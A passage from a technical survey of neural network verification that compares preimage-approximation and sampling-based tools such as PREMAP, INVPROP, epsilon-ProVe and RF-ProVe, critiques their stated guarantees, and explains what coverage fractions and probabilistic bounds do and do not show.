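In the running example, one can apply this idea to the unsafe inputs. A violation requires ReLU(z) > 0.5. The upper line (z + 1)/2 lies above the ReLU, so it must also exceed 0.5, which gives z > 0. The tool can now compute new bounds for z between 0 and 1. The ReLU is always on in this range, so z must exceed 0.5, which means x1 + x2 > 1.5. The tool has found the exact failing triangle in two passes without a cut, and the rest of the square is safe.

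Outer approximations are particularly useful for moving systems, where engineers want to know every state from which a vehicle could hit an obstacle. A vehicle outside an outer approximation of these states cannot hit the obstacle within the number of steps analyzed. A loose approximation is sound but useless, because it rules out far more states than necessary. Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a simple model of a moving object, looking ten steps back from an obstacle. INVPROP's approximation was 1.46 times as large as the true set, while that of an earlier method, ReBreach-LP, was about 4,000 times as large. INVPROP also took less than half the time.

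Zhang and colleagues adapted INVPROP to find safe regions by bounding the unsafe inputs for each output condition separately. On the parking task, it captured 90.9% of the safe inputs in 2.4 seconds, close to PREMAP's result. They later compared PREMAP with an updated version of INVPROP on three controllers and found larger differences. For the moon lander, INVPROP needed 256 polytopes and 325 seconds to capture 76% of the safe inputs, while PREMAP needed 12 polytopes and 8 seconds.

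PREMAP's advantage seems to come mainly from choosing better cuts. INVPROP's bounds can be tighter, but if it refines every layer, its computing time grows with the square of the number of layers. The time PREMAP spends using the output conditions grows only in proportion to the number of layers. For the pole on a cart, INVPROP's outer approximation was 12% too large and PREMAP's was 24% too large, but INVPROP took 225 seconds and PREMAP took 6. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's cuts with INVPROP's bounds.

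### PREMAP2

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, a version of PREMAP improved for larger networks, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition. The most important change is how the tool chooses which ReLU to split. PREMAP favors a ReLU that is on for about half of the sampled points, whereas PREMAP2 chooses mainly by how much a split would tighten the bounds.

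PREMAP and PREMAP2 were tested on networks that recognise traffic signs, with patches of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels at random positions. The goal was to capture 90% of the safe images within ten minutes. For a convolutional network, PREMAP succeeded in 36% of cases and PREMAP2 in 70%. For a simpler network, in which every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, PREMAP succeeded in 50% and PREMAP2 in 85%.

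The improvement on control tasks looks even larger when both tools split on ReLUs, as they did in Björklund and colleagues' comparison. On the moon lander, PREMAP had captured 49% of the safe inputs when it ran out of time after ten minutes, while PREMAP2 reached its target of 75% in 30 seconds. But Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that input splitting may suit some of these tasks better. With input splitting, the original PREMAP had reached 75% on the same range of moon lander inputs in 48 seconds. For the aircraft that follows a lead aircraft, it had reached 75% in about three minutes, while PREMAP2 with ReLU splitting was still at 47% after ten. PREMAP2 is therefore a clear advance for images, but not necessarily for networks with few inputs.

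PREMAP2 also estimates volumes more carefully. Each split divides the sampled points between two regions, so the smallest regions in the original tool end up with very few. PREMAP2 draws new points when this happens. It also reports a confidence interval, calculated by repeatedly sampling its points with replacement and re-estimating the volumes. With 2,000 points per region, the 90% interval was less than one percentage point wide in most tests.

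An interval shows how far to trust an estimate, but it doesn't prove the estimate correct. It is least informative when the coverage appears complete. If every sampled safe point lies in the polytopes, so does every point redrawn from that sample, and the interval shrinks to exactly 100% even if the polytopes miss a small safe area.

Björklund and colleagues also combine inner and outer approximations in a test on a two-input network trained to flag unusual data. PREMAP2 took seven seconds to compute an inner approximation of the inputs that the network treats as normal, and three seconds to compute an outer one. The network is guaranteed to treat every input inside the inner approximation as normal and to flag every input outside the outer one, so only the thin band between them is undecided. INVPROP had computed only the outer approximation.

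Another test compared how often a network predicts a high income for women and for men. PREMAP2 bounded the share between 51.1% and 53.2% for women and between 66.9% and 68.5% for men. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the network always exceeds the permitted difference of 0.15. But the difference between the two shares could be as small as 0.137 (66.9% minus 53.2%), so if the threshold applies to that difference, these bounds don't show whether the network exceeds it.

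### Networks with exact preimages by design

Developers who can train a new model may be able to avoid approximation altogether. In *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) propose TRIO, a type of model with several components, each with its own centre. A component's value is lowest at its centre and rises with distance, and the model's output is the smallest of these values.

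Suppose the property requires the output to be at most g. The output meets this limit exactly when at least one component does, and each component meets it exactly within an ellipsoid around its centre. The preimage is therefore a union of ellipsoids, at most one per component. For example, if a component is the squared distance from (0, 0), the limit 0.25 gives a circle of radius 0.5. A neural network can determine how fast each component rises, as long as the value always increases with distance. A one-dimensional search is then enough to find the radius.

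Hess and Feuerriegel prove that such models can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, but a complicated function may need a very large number of ellipsoids. The ellipsoids can also overlap, so their volumes can't simply be added, as those of PREMAP's polytopes can. The preimage is exact only for the trained model. For example, if the model predicts the stress on a machine part, every input in the preimage has a low predicted stress, but the real stress may be higher.

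## Regions safe with high probability

For larger networks, PREMAP may need hundreds of polytopes and still miss much of the safe input set. Researchers at the University of Verona and their colleagues have developed three faster tools that give a weaker guarantee. CountingProVe, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe draw random inputs from a region, run the network on them, and infer how much of the region is safe.

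Sampling works for any network that a computer can run, whatever its activation functions. It can also test the deployed network, including its rounding errors, whereas most proofs concern an idealised version with exact arithmetic. However, sampling cannot guarantee that every input in a region is safe. It can only put an upper bound on the share of inputs that fail, without showing where the failures are.

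### Wilks's rule

Suppose that a share p of a box is safe. An input drawn evenly at random from the box passes with probability p, and n independent inputs all pass with probability pⁿ. If p is below a required share R, this probability is less than Rⁿ. A tool that wants to limit the chance of accepting such a box to δ therefore needs Rⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

For δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, the right-hand side is 1,378.1, so the tool needs to test 1,379 inputs. If they all pass, it can report with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is safe. The number of tests is the same whether the network's input has two dimensions or 784.

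The rule is a special case of a result Samuel Wilks published in *Statistical Prediction with Special Reference to the Problem of Tolerance Limits* (1942). Wilks showed that, with probability 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of all future values will be no smaller than the smallest of n observed values, whatever the distribution. For a network whose output must be at least 0, the box passes if the smallest sampled output is at least 0. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* reports that the same method has become popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and fits existing regulation.

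Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the permitted share of failing inputs. Going from 99.9% to 99.9999% confidence only doubles the sample, to 2,757 inputs. At 99.9% confidence, lowering the permitted failing share from 0.5% to 0.005% multiplies the sample by 100, to about 138,000 inputs. No finite sample can lower that share to zero.

The confidence level limits how often a bad box passes the test, but it is also easy to misread as the chance that a box that passed is good. If a tool tested 10,000 boxes that all had slightly too many failures, about ten would pass, and every box in its report would be bad.

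### Sharing confidence over many boxes

A region report with thousands of boxes is correct only if all of its claims hold. If each of m independent tests is reliable with probability 1 − Rⁿ, all of them are reliable with probability (1 − Rⁿ)^m. For 10,000 boxes and an overall confidence of 99.9%, each box needs 3,216 samples instead of 1,379. Ten times as many boxes would add only about 460 samples per box.

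In the ε-ProVe paper, Marzari and colleagues use 3,500 samples per box, enough for about 41,600 tests. Their theorem sets m by the number of boxes in the final list. Strictly, m should include every box the tool tests, since each test of a bad box is another chance to accept it by mistake. Using 4,006 samples per box would fix this, because the experiments allow at most 18 successive splits, which can create no more than 524,287 boxes.

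### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, from the counting paper by Marzari and colleagues, estimates only the violation rate and returns no regions. It adapts a method for counting the solutions of logic puzzles:

1. It tries to count the violations exactly, but gives up after a fraction of a second.
2. If the count didn't finish, it samples failing inputs and cuts the domain at their median along one input. About half of the failures should then lie on each side.
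3. It chooses one side at random and discards the other.
4. It repeats these steps on the remaining part until the exact count finishes.
5. It expresses the failing volume in that part as a share of the original domain. After s cuts, it multiplies this share by 2^s and divides the result by 2^β, where β is a small safety margin.

In the example square, half of the failing triangle lies to the right of x1 = 0.854. If CountingProVe cuts there, the failures on each side make up 6.25% of the square. Doubling this gives 12.5%, which is the true rate, and the margin for β = 0.02 lowers the result to 12.3%.

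A poor cut makes a single estimate unreliable. If the tool cuts at x1 = 0.75, the left side contains a quarter of the failures and the right side three quarters. The estimate is then either 6.2% or 18.5%, depending on which side the tool randomly keeps. The average is still 12.3%, because every failing input has the same chance of being kept.

This holds for any number of cuts. Each failing input survives s random choices with probability 1/2^s. Multiplying by 2^s cancels this factor, so the average estimate is the true rate divided by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so a single estimate exceeds the true rate with probability at most 1/2^β.

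For β = 0.02, the probability that a single run's estimate is too high can be as much as 98.6%, which is almost no guarantee. CountingProVe therefore runs the procedure 350 times and keeps the lowest estimate as its lower bound. This bound is too high only if all 350 estimates are, which happens with probability at most 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%. Bad cuts can make the bound very loose, but they don't raise this limit on the probability of error.

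The tool computes an upper bound by applying the same procedure to the safe inputs and subtracting the result from 100%. Marzari and colleagues claim the same confidence for the interval as for each end, but their proof doesn't support this. Each end can be wrong with a probability of up to 0.8%. The union bound adds these probabilities, so the interval can be wrong with a probability of up to 1.6%. The guaranteed confidence is therefore 98.4% instead of the "at least 99%" in the paper's tables. Raising the number of runs from 350 to 383 would guarantee 99% confidence.

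The margin also limits how narrow the interval can be. Even if every cut split the failures and the safe inputs perfectly, the interval would still be 1.4 percentage points wide at β = 0.02. CountingProVe therefore can't show that a violation rate is zero. For five ACAS Xu networks on which property 3 holds, its intervals start at 0% and end between 2.3% and 2.9%.

A larger margin saves time but widens the interval. For a small network with a true violation rate of 55.2%, the standard settings gave an interval from 54.1% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and five runs, the tool took 32 seconds but gave an interval from 19.4% to 84.4%.

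### ε-ProVe

ε-ProVe lists the boxes themselves. It samples a box and records the lowest and highest output. If the lowest is at least 0, it labels the box safe, and if the highest is below 0, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the box and tests the parts, down to a minimum size. This is the loop of a branch-and-bound verifier with sampling in place of guaranteed bounds.

The tool also uses the samples to choose where to cut. Marzari and colleagues tried five rules for this, and the best one searches for the cut that best separates the safe samples from the failing ones. On ACAS Xu network 2.1, this rule produced 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. Choosing an input at random and cutting at the mean of the safe samples produced 31,515 boxes and took five minutes.

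The theorem behind ε-ProVe guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that at most a share 1 − R of each box reported as safe is unsafe. It also guarantees that if the safe inputs form boxes whose sides are all at least k times ε, the tool's smallest side length, the tool finds at least a share ((k − 2)/k)^d of those inputs, where d is the number of input dimensions.

The formula comes from fitting boxes to a grid with spacing ε. A safe box that is ten cells wide may begin and end in the middle of a cell, so the tool might lose up to two cells' width and keep only eight tenths. The same can happen along every input, and the losses multiply:

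| Number of inputs | Guaranteed coverage for k = 10 | k needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 39 |
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 33% | 96 |
| 22 (robot navigation) | 0.7% | 419 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the theorem also requires the smallest box to take up more than 1 − R of the domain. Otherwise, a small safe box could sit inside a larger, mostly failing one, and the tool could sample only failures and label the whole box unsafe. With five inputs and k = 10, the smallest box takes up at most 0.001% of the domain, so R would have to exceed 99.999%, which requires about 690,000 samples for a single box. The experiments use R = 99.5%, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the ACAS Xu results.

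Nor does it apply to the example square, because boxes can't follow its diagonal boundary exactly. (The paper's own illustration of a safe set is a poor guide here, since it contains the point (1, 0), which an earlier example in the paper gives as a counterexample.)

In practice, coverage is much better than the theorem suggests. On network 2.1, ε-ProVe found about 98% of the safe inputs. Across all the networks Marzari and colleagues tested, it underestimated the safe share by 1.3% on average.

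They also checked the guarantee about failures by running an exact count inside each of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for a network with two inputs. Two of these boxes did contain real counterexamples, which made up 0.03% and 0.05% of their area, far below the permitted 0.5%.

### Measured violation rates on ACAS Xu

Marzari and colleagues also estimated the violation rates by running each network on a million random inputs from the whole domain. The table compares the results for property 2 on five networks.

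| Network | CountingProVe: failing | ε-ProVe: safe | ε-ProVe: boxes | Plain sampling: failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 97.47% | 2,462 | 0.75% |
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 95.69% | 2,165 | 2.65% |
| 3.3 | 0% to 2.54% | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 4.9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 99.62% | 601 | 0.15% |
| 5.7 | 1.75% to 5.15% | 96.15% | 1,452 | 2.80% |

For network 2.1, CountingProVe took 246 minutes, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds and plain sampling took 0.6 seconds. They ran on different computers, but not different enough to explain the gap.

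Plain sampling is also the most precise of the three for this purpose. With a million samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.16 percentage points at 99% confidence, without any assumption about the network. The violation rate of network 2.1 therefore lies between 0.59% and 0.91%, whereas CountingProVe's interval is more than four percentage points wide.

Plain sampling can therefore rank the networks, which was not possible with CountingProVe's intervals. Networks with the same verdict differ almost twentyfold in their sampled rates, from 0.15% for network 4.9 to 2.80% for network 5.7.

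CountingProVe could have an advantage when failures are too rare to appear in a million samples. But it also uses sampled failures to place its cuts, and if it finds none, it splits at random, which can make the bounds very loose. For failure rates around 1%, plain sampling is clearly the better choice.

ε-ProVe's result for network 2.1 is lower than the sampled safe share because the tool leaves out boxes it can't settle. If at least 99.5% of every listed box is safe, at least 96.98% of the domain is, so the violation rate is at most 3.02%. This is a looser limit than plain sampling gives, but ε-ProVe also shows where the probably safe inputs are.

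For network 3.3, ε-ProVe drew 3,500 inputs from the whole domain, saw no failure and returned a single safe box. A network that failed on 0.01% of the domain would get the same result about 70% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the network never fails. Marzari and colleagues used VeriNet, an ordinary verifier, to confirm that network 3.3 is safe.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) presents ProbabilityBounds, an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the violation rate and tightens them as it runs. On three ACAS Xu networks, it narrowed the gap between the bounds for property 2 to less than 0.7% within an hour, while an exact count took at least four hours. For two of the networks, it took ten seconds to prove a tighter upper bound than the one ε-ProVe took at least 57 seconds to estimate.

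### RF-ProVe

ε-ProVe divides the domain with a single sequence of cuts, so an unlucky early cut can break a large safe area into many small boxes. RF-ProVe, introduced in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, gets its boxes from many decision trees instead. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is x1 below 0.5?", and the inputs that give the same answers form a box. The tool works as follows:

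1. It draws 20,000 random inputs and runs the network on them to see which are safe.
2. It trains many trees to separate safe inputs from failing ones. Each tree sees a different random selection of the inputs and asks at most five questions in a row.
3. It collects every box that contains only safe samples.
4. If a box contains fewer than 1,379 samples, the tool draws 1,379 new inputs from it and discards the box if any of them fails.
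5. It removes duplicates and stops once the boxes cover the target share of the safe inputs.

Each box comes from at most five questions, so an engineer can read it as a short list of conditions even if the network has many inputs.

The fourth step is essential because a box with few samples can look safe by luck. On a simulated moon lander, this step reduced the share of the reported region that failed from 3.5% to 0.3%, and the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

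Boxes from different trees can overlap. In the example square, one tree might produce the left half and another the lower half. Their areas add up to 100%, but together they cover only 75%, so the tool has to estimate coverage by sampling.

Dubinsrejoin, the task of steering an aircraft towards a lead aircraft, is a demanding test for all these tools. The target was 90% preimage coverage.

| Tool | Regions | Preimage coverage | Failing share of reported regions | Time |
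|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

Only RF-ProVe reached the target, with about a seventh as many regions as PREMAP and in a tenth of the time. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before reaching it. However, about one in 330 inputs in RF-ProVe's boxes fails, whereas every input in PREMAP's 1,002 polytopes is safe.

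RF-ProVe's advantage in compactness is smaller on easier tasks. For the VCAS networks, RF-ProVe and PREMAP both needed 15 regions on average for about 90% coverage, but RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds and PREMAP took 12.8.

RF-ProVe's guarantee is weaker than its definition of the problem suggests, for three reasons:

- **Confidence.** The definition promises 99.9% confidence for the whole set of boxes, but the algorithm uses the sample size for a single box. If it tested 136 bad boxes, the chance that at least one would pass is almost 13%.
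- **Overlap.** The theorem says that at most 0.5% of the combined region fails, but this doesn't follow when boxes overlap. Suppose two boxes of equal size share nine tenths of their volume, and 0.5% of each fails, all of it outside the shared part. Then 0.9% of the combined region fails.
- **Reused samples.** A box that already contains 1,379 training samples skips the new test. But the tree placed the sides of the box to keep failing samples out, so these samples are not an independent check.

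All three problems have simple remedies: larger samples, a correction for overlap and a fresh test for every box. The measured error of 0.3% suggests that the problems had little effect in the experiments, but a developer who relies on the stated guarantee would need these remedies.

### What half a percent can contain

A box labelled safe with R = 99.5% may still contain counterexamples, and a deliberate search can find them much more easily than random sampling can. In the example square, the box where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.7525 has an upper right corner slightly past the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, so about 0.02% of the box fails. A test with 3,500 random inputs misses the failing corner half the time.

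The fast gradient sign method finds a counterexample in one step. Everywhere in this box, the output falls as either input grows, so the method moves from the centre to (0.7525, 0.7525), where the output is −0.005. The sampling guarantee is correct, since far less than 0.5% of the box fails, but it does not protect against someone who chooses the inputs.

A failing region that fills only 0.5% of a box can also cover a wide range of situations. A single failing block of that volume can extend over 35% of every input's range when there are five inputs, and 79% when there are 22. Even without an attacker, a network that makes ten decisions a second on inputs spread evenly over such a box would fail 180 times an hour. Real inputs are rarely spread evenly, so the rate could be much lower or much higher. For example, the navigation robots tested by Corsi and colleagues collided far more often when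 they started near failing inputs.

The RF-ProVe paper recommends the method for safety-critical uses in which soundness "can be slightly relaxed" in return for more information about the network. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) add that an ordinary verifier treats all violations equally. They present sampling as a complement to proof, for queries that verifiers can't settle.

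Reporting a region as safe with high probability is useful when the result would otherwise be "unknown", because an engineer at least learns that, for example, 99.5% or more of the region is probably safe. This is weak support for safety when an attacker can choose the inputs or a single failure is unacceptable. In those cases, the engineer still needs a proof for every input that the system accepts.

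Marzari and colleagues concede in the same paper that Wilks's rule gives "weaker" guarantees than some other probabilistic methods, because it doesn't limit how badly the remaining inputs fail. They therefore add a correction from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small values. The correction uses the gaps between the lowest sampled values to estimate how much lower the true minimum could be. With it, they claim a guarantee for the whole region.

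The claim depends on assumptions about the distribution of the outputs, and the correction can fall short. In the paper's small example, the network's true maximum is 18.89, but the corrected estimate from 10,000 samples was 18.83. The method, PT-LiRPA, therefore estimates the range of each neuron inside the network instead of correcting the output directly, and uses these ranges to compute linear bounds such as CROWN's. In the example, this gave a lower limit of −34.9, compared with −42 from CROWN alone and a true minimum of −33. The linear bounds add some slack, which can compensate for errors in the estimated ranges, but the result is still not a proof.

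### Combining samples with attacks and proofs

PT-LiRPA runs an attack before it starts sampling. Attacking each box in a list would also help, because it would catch failures like the corner in the example. A box that withstands the attack and passes the sampling test is more trustworthy, though still not proved safe.

A tool can also use sampling only to find promising boxes and then try to prove each one. For Dubinsrejoin, this would take 136 queries to an ordinary verifier, one per box. The tool could report the proved boxes as verified regions, split those with counterexamples, and list the rest separately with their statistical guarantee. The RF-ProVe paper lists such combinations as future work.

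*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also uses sampled inputs in its search, but it returns a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a network is safe. On the ACAS Xu networks, its bounds were closer together than those of the earlier tool ProbStar, which took a similar time. An ordinary branch-and-bound method timed out on every network. The results cannot be compared with the violation rates above because this paper's version of property 2 counts an input as unsafe if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, not the highest.

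## What a coverage fraction measures and what it leaves out

A coverage fraction is the total size of the regions in which a tool has proved the property, divided by the size of the domain. It depends on the network, but also on how long the tool ran, how much weight each input gets and where the domain's borders are. With the same list of boxes, the example network can correctly be reported as 54%, 81% or 97% verified.

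### A lower and an upper limit

Let V be the verified share of the domain and W the share that lies in wholly violating regions. Every input in the first group is safe and no input in the second group is, so the true safe share S satisfies

V ≤ S ≤ 1 − W.

After two rounds of splitting the example square, V is 81.25% and W is 6.25%, so between 81.25% and 93.75% of the inputs are safe. After three rounds, the range narrows to between 84.4% and 90.6%. The true value, 87.5%, lies within both ranges. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* proves the same inequality for inputs that follow a probability distribution, with probabilities in place of volumes.

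V alone gives only a minimum for the share of the domain where the property holds. If a tool reports "97% verified", the property may fail throughout the other 3% or hold throughout it, or the tool may never have reached that part of the domain. Reporting W, the share shown to violate the property, narrows the possibilities. If W is 0, the property may still hold everywhere. If W is 2.9%, only 0.1% of the domain is undecided, so running the tool for longer can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the verified share.

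The upper limit is valid only if W includes only regions in which every input fails. VERAPAK's UNSAFE label, as Davis and colleagues define it, doesn't guarantee this. Both limits also require regions that don't overlap, so we can't simply add up the sizes of RF-ProVe's boxes.

### Other figures called coverage

Preimage coverage divides the verified volume by the volume of all truly safe inputs, whereas the coverage fraction divides it by the volume of the domain. For example, the network 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) is safe on only 12.5% of the square. A tool that verifies all of these safe inputs reaches a preimage coverage of 100% but a coverage fraction of 12.5%. A developer who reads "100% coverage" as a statement about the domain would think the network is safe everywhere, although it fails on 87.5% of the square.

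Tools usually estimate preimage coverage from random samples, but the limits above also give a guaranteed minimum. Since S is at most 1 − W, preimage coverage is at least V/(1 − W). After two rounds on the example square, this minimum is 81.25/93.75, or 86.7%, and the true value is 92.9%.

Neuron coverage comes from testing and involves no proof. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input switches on, just as line coverage is the share of a program's lines that a test suite runs. The example network has one ReLU, and the input (0.6, 0.6) switches it on. This one test gives 100% neuron coverage, but the network's output is 0.3, so the test doesn't reveal that the property is false.

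### How the inputs are weighted

Measuring coverage by volume treats all inputs in the domain as equally likely. If high values are more common, with density 4·x1·x2, inputs near (1, 1) are four times as likely as inputs near (0.5, 0.5), and the failing share of the example rises from 12.5% to 34.4%. If low values are more common, with density 4·(1 − x1)·(1 − x2), the failing share is only 1.0%.

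The table applies all three weightings to the boxes from the second round of splitting. The regions and their proofs are the same in every row.

| More common inputs | Verified | Wholly violating | Neither | True failing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 81.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| High values | 53.5% | 19.1% | 27.3% | 34.4% |
| Low values | 97.3% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

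Equal weighting isn't neutral, because it depends on which quantities describe the inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 are the speeds of two vehicles, and another engineer uses their kinetic energies instead, which grow with the square of the speed. Weighting the energies equally gives the density 4·x1·x2 over the speeds. Both engineers could say they weighted all inputs equally, but one would report 81% and the other 54%.

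If developers have recorded inputs from real use, they can count how many fall in verified regions. This count is usually more informative than the regions' volume, but only while the conditions of use stay the same. No way of weighting inputs captures the risk from an attacker, who needs only one failing input, however rare.

### Dimension, location and padding

When a network has many inputs, a tool can verify a box that spans almost the full range of every input and still report a coverage fraction close to zero. A box that spans 99% of each input's range fills 95% of the domain if there are five inputs, but only 0.04% if there are 784, as in a small image of a digit.

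A high coverage fraction can be misleading because the unverified part may still span most of the range of every input. If a tool has verified 97% of a domain with 784 inputs, the other 3% could be a single box that covers 99.6% of each input's range. With five inputs, such a box would cover about half of each range. Coverage fractions are therefore not comparable between networks with different numbers of inputs.

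Two networks with the same coverage fraction can also fail in different places. The example network and the network 0.5 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) are both safe on 87.5% of the square. Suppose x1 and x2 are a robot's distances to the nearest obstacles on its left and right, and the property requires a suitable speed. The example network fails where x1 + x2 is greater than 1.5, in open space, where a badly chosen speed may only waste time. The second network fails where x1 + x2 is less than 0.5, with obstacles close on both sides.

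Weighting by frequency doesn't solve this problem, because the most dangerous situations may also be the rarest. Engineers can instead define the critical part of the domain in advance and report its coverage separately. In the part where both distances are below 0.25, the first network is safe everywhere and the second is safe nowhere.

A developer can also raise the safe share by adding easy inputs. If the example's domain grows from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] for both inputs, its area quadruples, but the failing triangle stays the same size. Everywhere in the added area, at least one input is negative or zero, so the ReLU is off and the output is 0.5. The safe share rises from 87.5% to 96.9% with no change to the network. Fixing the domain before verification prevents this, and it also prevents developers from narrowing the domain to exclude failures. Weighting inputs by real use also helps, because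 inputs that never occur then get no weight.

### Bounding the probability of a failure

Some tools let the user specify an input distribution and compute bounds on the probability that the network satisfies the property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* does this for inputs with Gaussian noise, using "hulls", which are boxes aligned with the distribution. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one simple formula per input, so the tool can calculate it without sampling.

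The method works as follows:

1. It starts with one large box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability.
2. It selects the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on random points from it.
3. If some points are safe and others fail, it keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the limit.
4. It fits a regression tree to the points. The tree cuts the box into smaller boxes, ideally along the border between safe and failing inputs.
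5. It uses CROWN's bounds to sort the new boxes into safe, wholly violating and undecided, then returns to step 2.

As in PREMAP, the samples affect only the cuts and not the proofs.

The team tested nine ACAS Xu networks on its own version of property 2. The gap between the lower and upper limits ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 to 12.0 for the earlier tool ProbStar. The gap was smallest on network 1.6, where the team had also tried 250 combinations of settings to find the best, so the other eight networks are a fairer test.

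The hull method is better than ProbStar at proving safety but not at proving failure. Its lower limit on the safe probability was higher on all nine networks, but ProbStar's upper limit was lower on eight and equal on the ninth. For network 3.1, for example, the hull method proved that at least 92.3% of the probability is safe, and ProbStar proved that at most 97.0% is. If both tools are sound, a report can combine the better limit from each.

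The paper proves that the total undecided probability eventually falls below any chosen threshold. Its experiments used a weaker stopping rule, which required only that no single undecided box have a probability above 0.001%. A gap of 7.6 percentage points therefore consists of more than 7,600 boxes. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. An interval that wide is almost useless for a decision, even though it is narrower than ProbStar's.

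*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on ReLUs instead of inputs. It checks whether the network satisfies the property with at least a required probability, such as 95%. For each combination of ReLU states it has reached, it computes linear bounds on the output. An input counts towards the combination's lower probability limit if the bounds guarantee that it is safe and belongs to the combination, and towards the upper limit if they only allow this. The tool adds up the limits over all combinations and stops once the lower total reaches the required probability or the upper total falls below it.

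In the running example with equally likely inputs, one split on the only ReLU brings both limits to 87.5%, which is enough to decide whether any required probability is met.

Wang and Tsiotras compared their tool, BaB-prob, with PROVEN, which computes linear bounds once and doesn't split, and with PV, which splits on inputs and comes from the paper that introduced ProbabilityBounds. For the image networks, the question was whether a correctly classified image keeps its label with at least 95% probability when Gaussian noise is added. The table gives the share of queries each tool answered within two minutes. For BaB-prob, it uses the better of the tool's two versions.

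| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| Small photographs, the largest convolutional network | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% |

Splitting on ReLUs works better for images, while splitting on inputs works better for ACAS Xu. This matches the results for ordinary verifiers and for PREMAP.

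Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but the proof assumes exact probabilities. Calculating the probability of a region with many slanted faces takes too long, so in the experiments they estimated it from random samples. Their confidence in the answers was above 99.99% in nearly all cases. A "true" from BaB-prob is therefore a very reliable statistical result, not a proof. The hull method, by contrast, can calculate the probabilities of its boxes directly. BaB-prob returns only "true" or "false", without a list of regions.

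### When nobody knows the exact distribution

Both methods need a precise input distribution, which engineers rarely have. They may know how often each input is high but not whether two inputs tend to be high together.

In the example, let x1 and x2 each be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they are independent, the network fails 12.5% of the time. If they are always equal, it fails whenever both exceed 0.75, or 25% of the time. If x2 always equals 1 − x1, the sum is always 1 and the network never fails. In the worst case, x1 and x2 sum to just above 1.5 whenever x1 is above 0.5, and the network fails almost 50% of the time. All of these cases are consistent with what the engineer knows about each input separately.

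*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) proposes a way to compute lower and upper limits on the probability that a property holds. The limits are valid for every input distribution compatible with the available knowledge. An interval belief structure is a list of ranges for one input, each with a lowest and highest possible probability. For example, x1 might lie above 0.5 with a probability between 40% and 60%. A copula describes how inputs depend on each other, and an imprecise copula is a pair of limits on that dependence. The method carries both through the network layer by layer to compute the limits on the probability.

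Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, and the computation it needs grows exponentially. When a neuron adds up several inputs, the method creates a new range for every combination of the old ones, so five inputs with ten ranges each give 100,000 ranges after the first sum. Until such a method works in practice, engineers can calculate the coverage fraction under several plausible distributions and report the lowest result. This takes little computation because the regions stay the same, but it guarantees nothing about distributions they did not try.

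### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Most verified shares apply to an idealised network that never rounds. Because a deployed network does round, its results can even depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers.

The example network shows this at x1 = 0.75 + 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.75000006) and x2 = 0.75. In exact arithmetic, the output is −2⁻²⁴, so the input violates the property. If a program uses 32-bit numbers and adds the inputs first, their sum lies halfway between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers and rounds to 1.5, so the output is 0 and the property holds. If the program instead subtracts 1 from x1 before adding x2, no rounding occurs and the output is −2⁻²⁴. At this point, the claim that every input in this box fails is therefore false for the first program and true for the second, although both implement the same formula.

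Researchers have known about such problems for years. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents techniques for finding inputs that prove two verifiers wrong. *TAO* (2025) lists reasons results vary between deployed systems, including the order of additions, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling.

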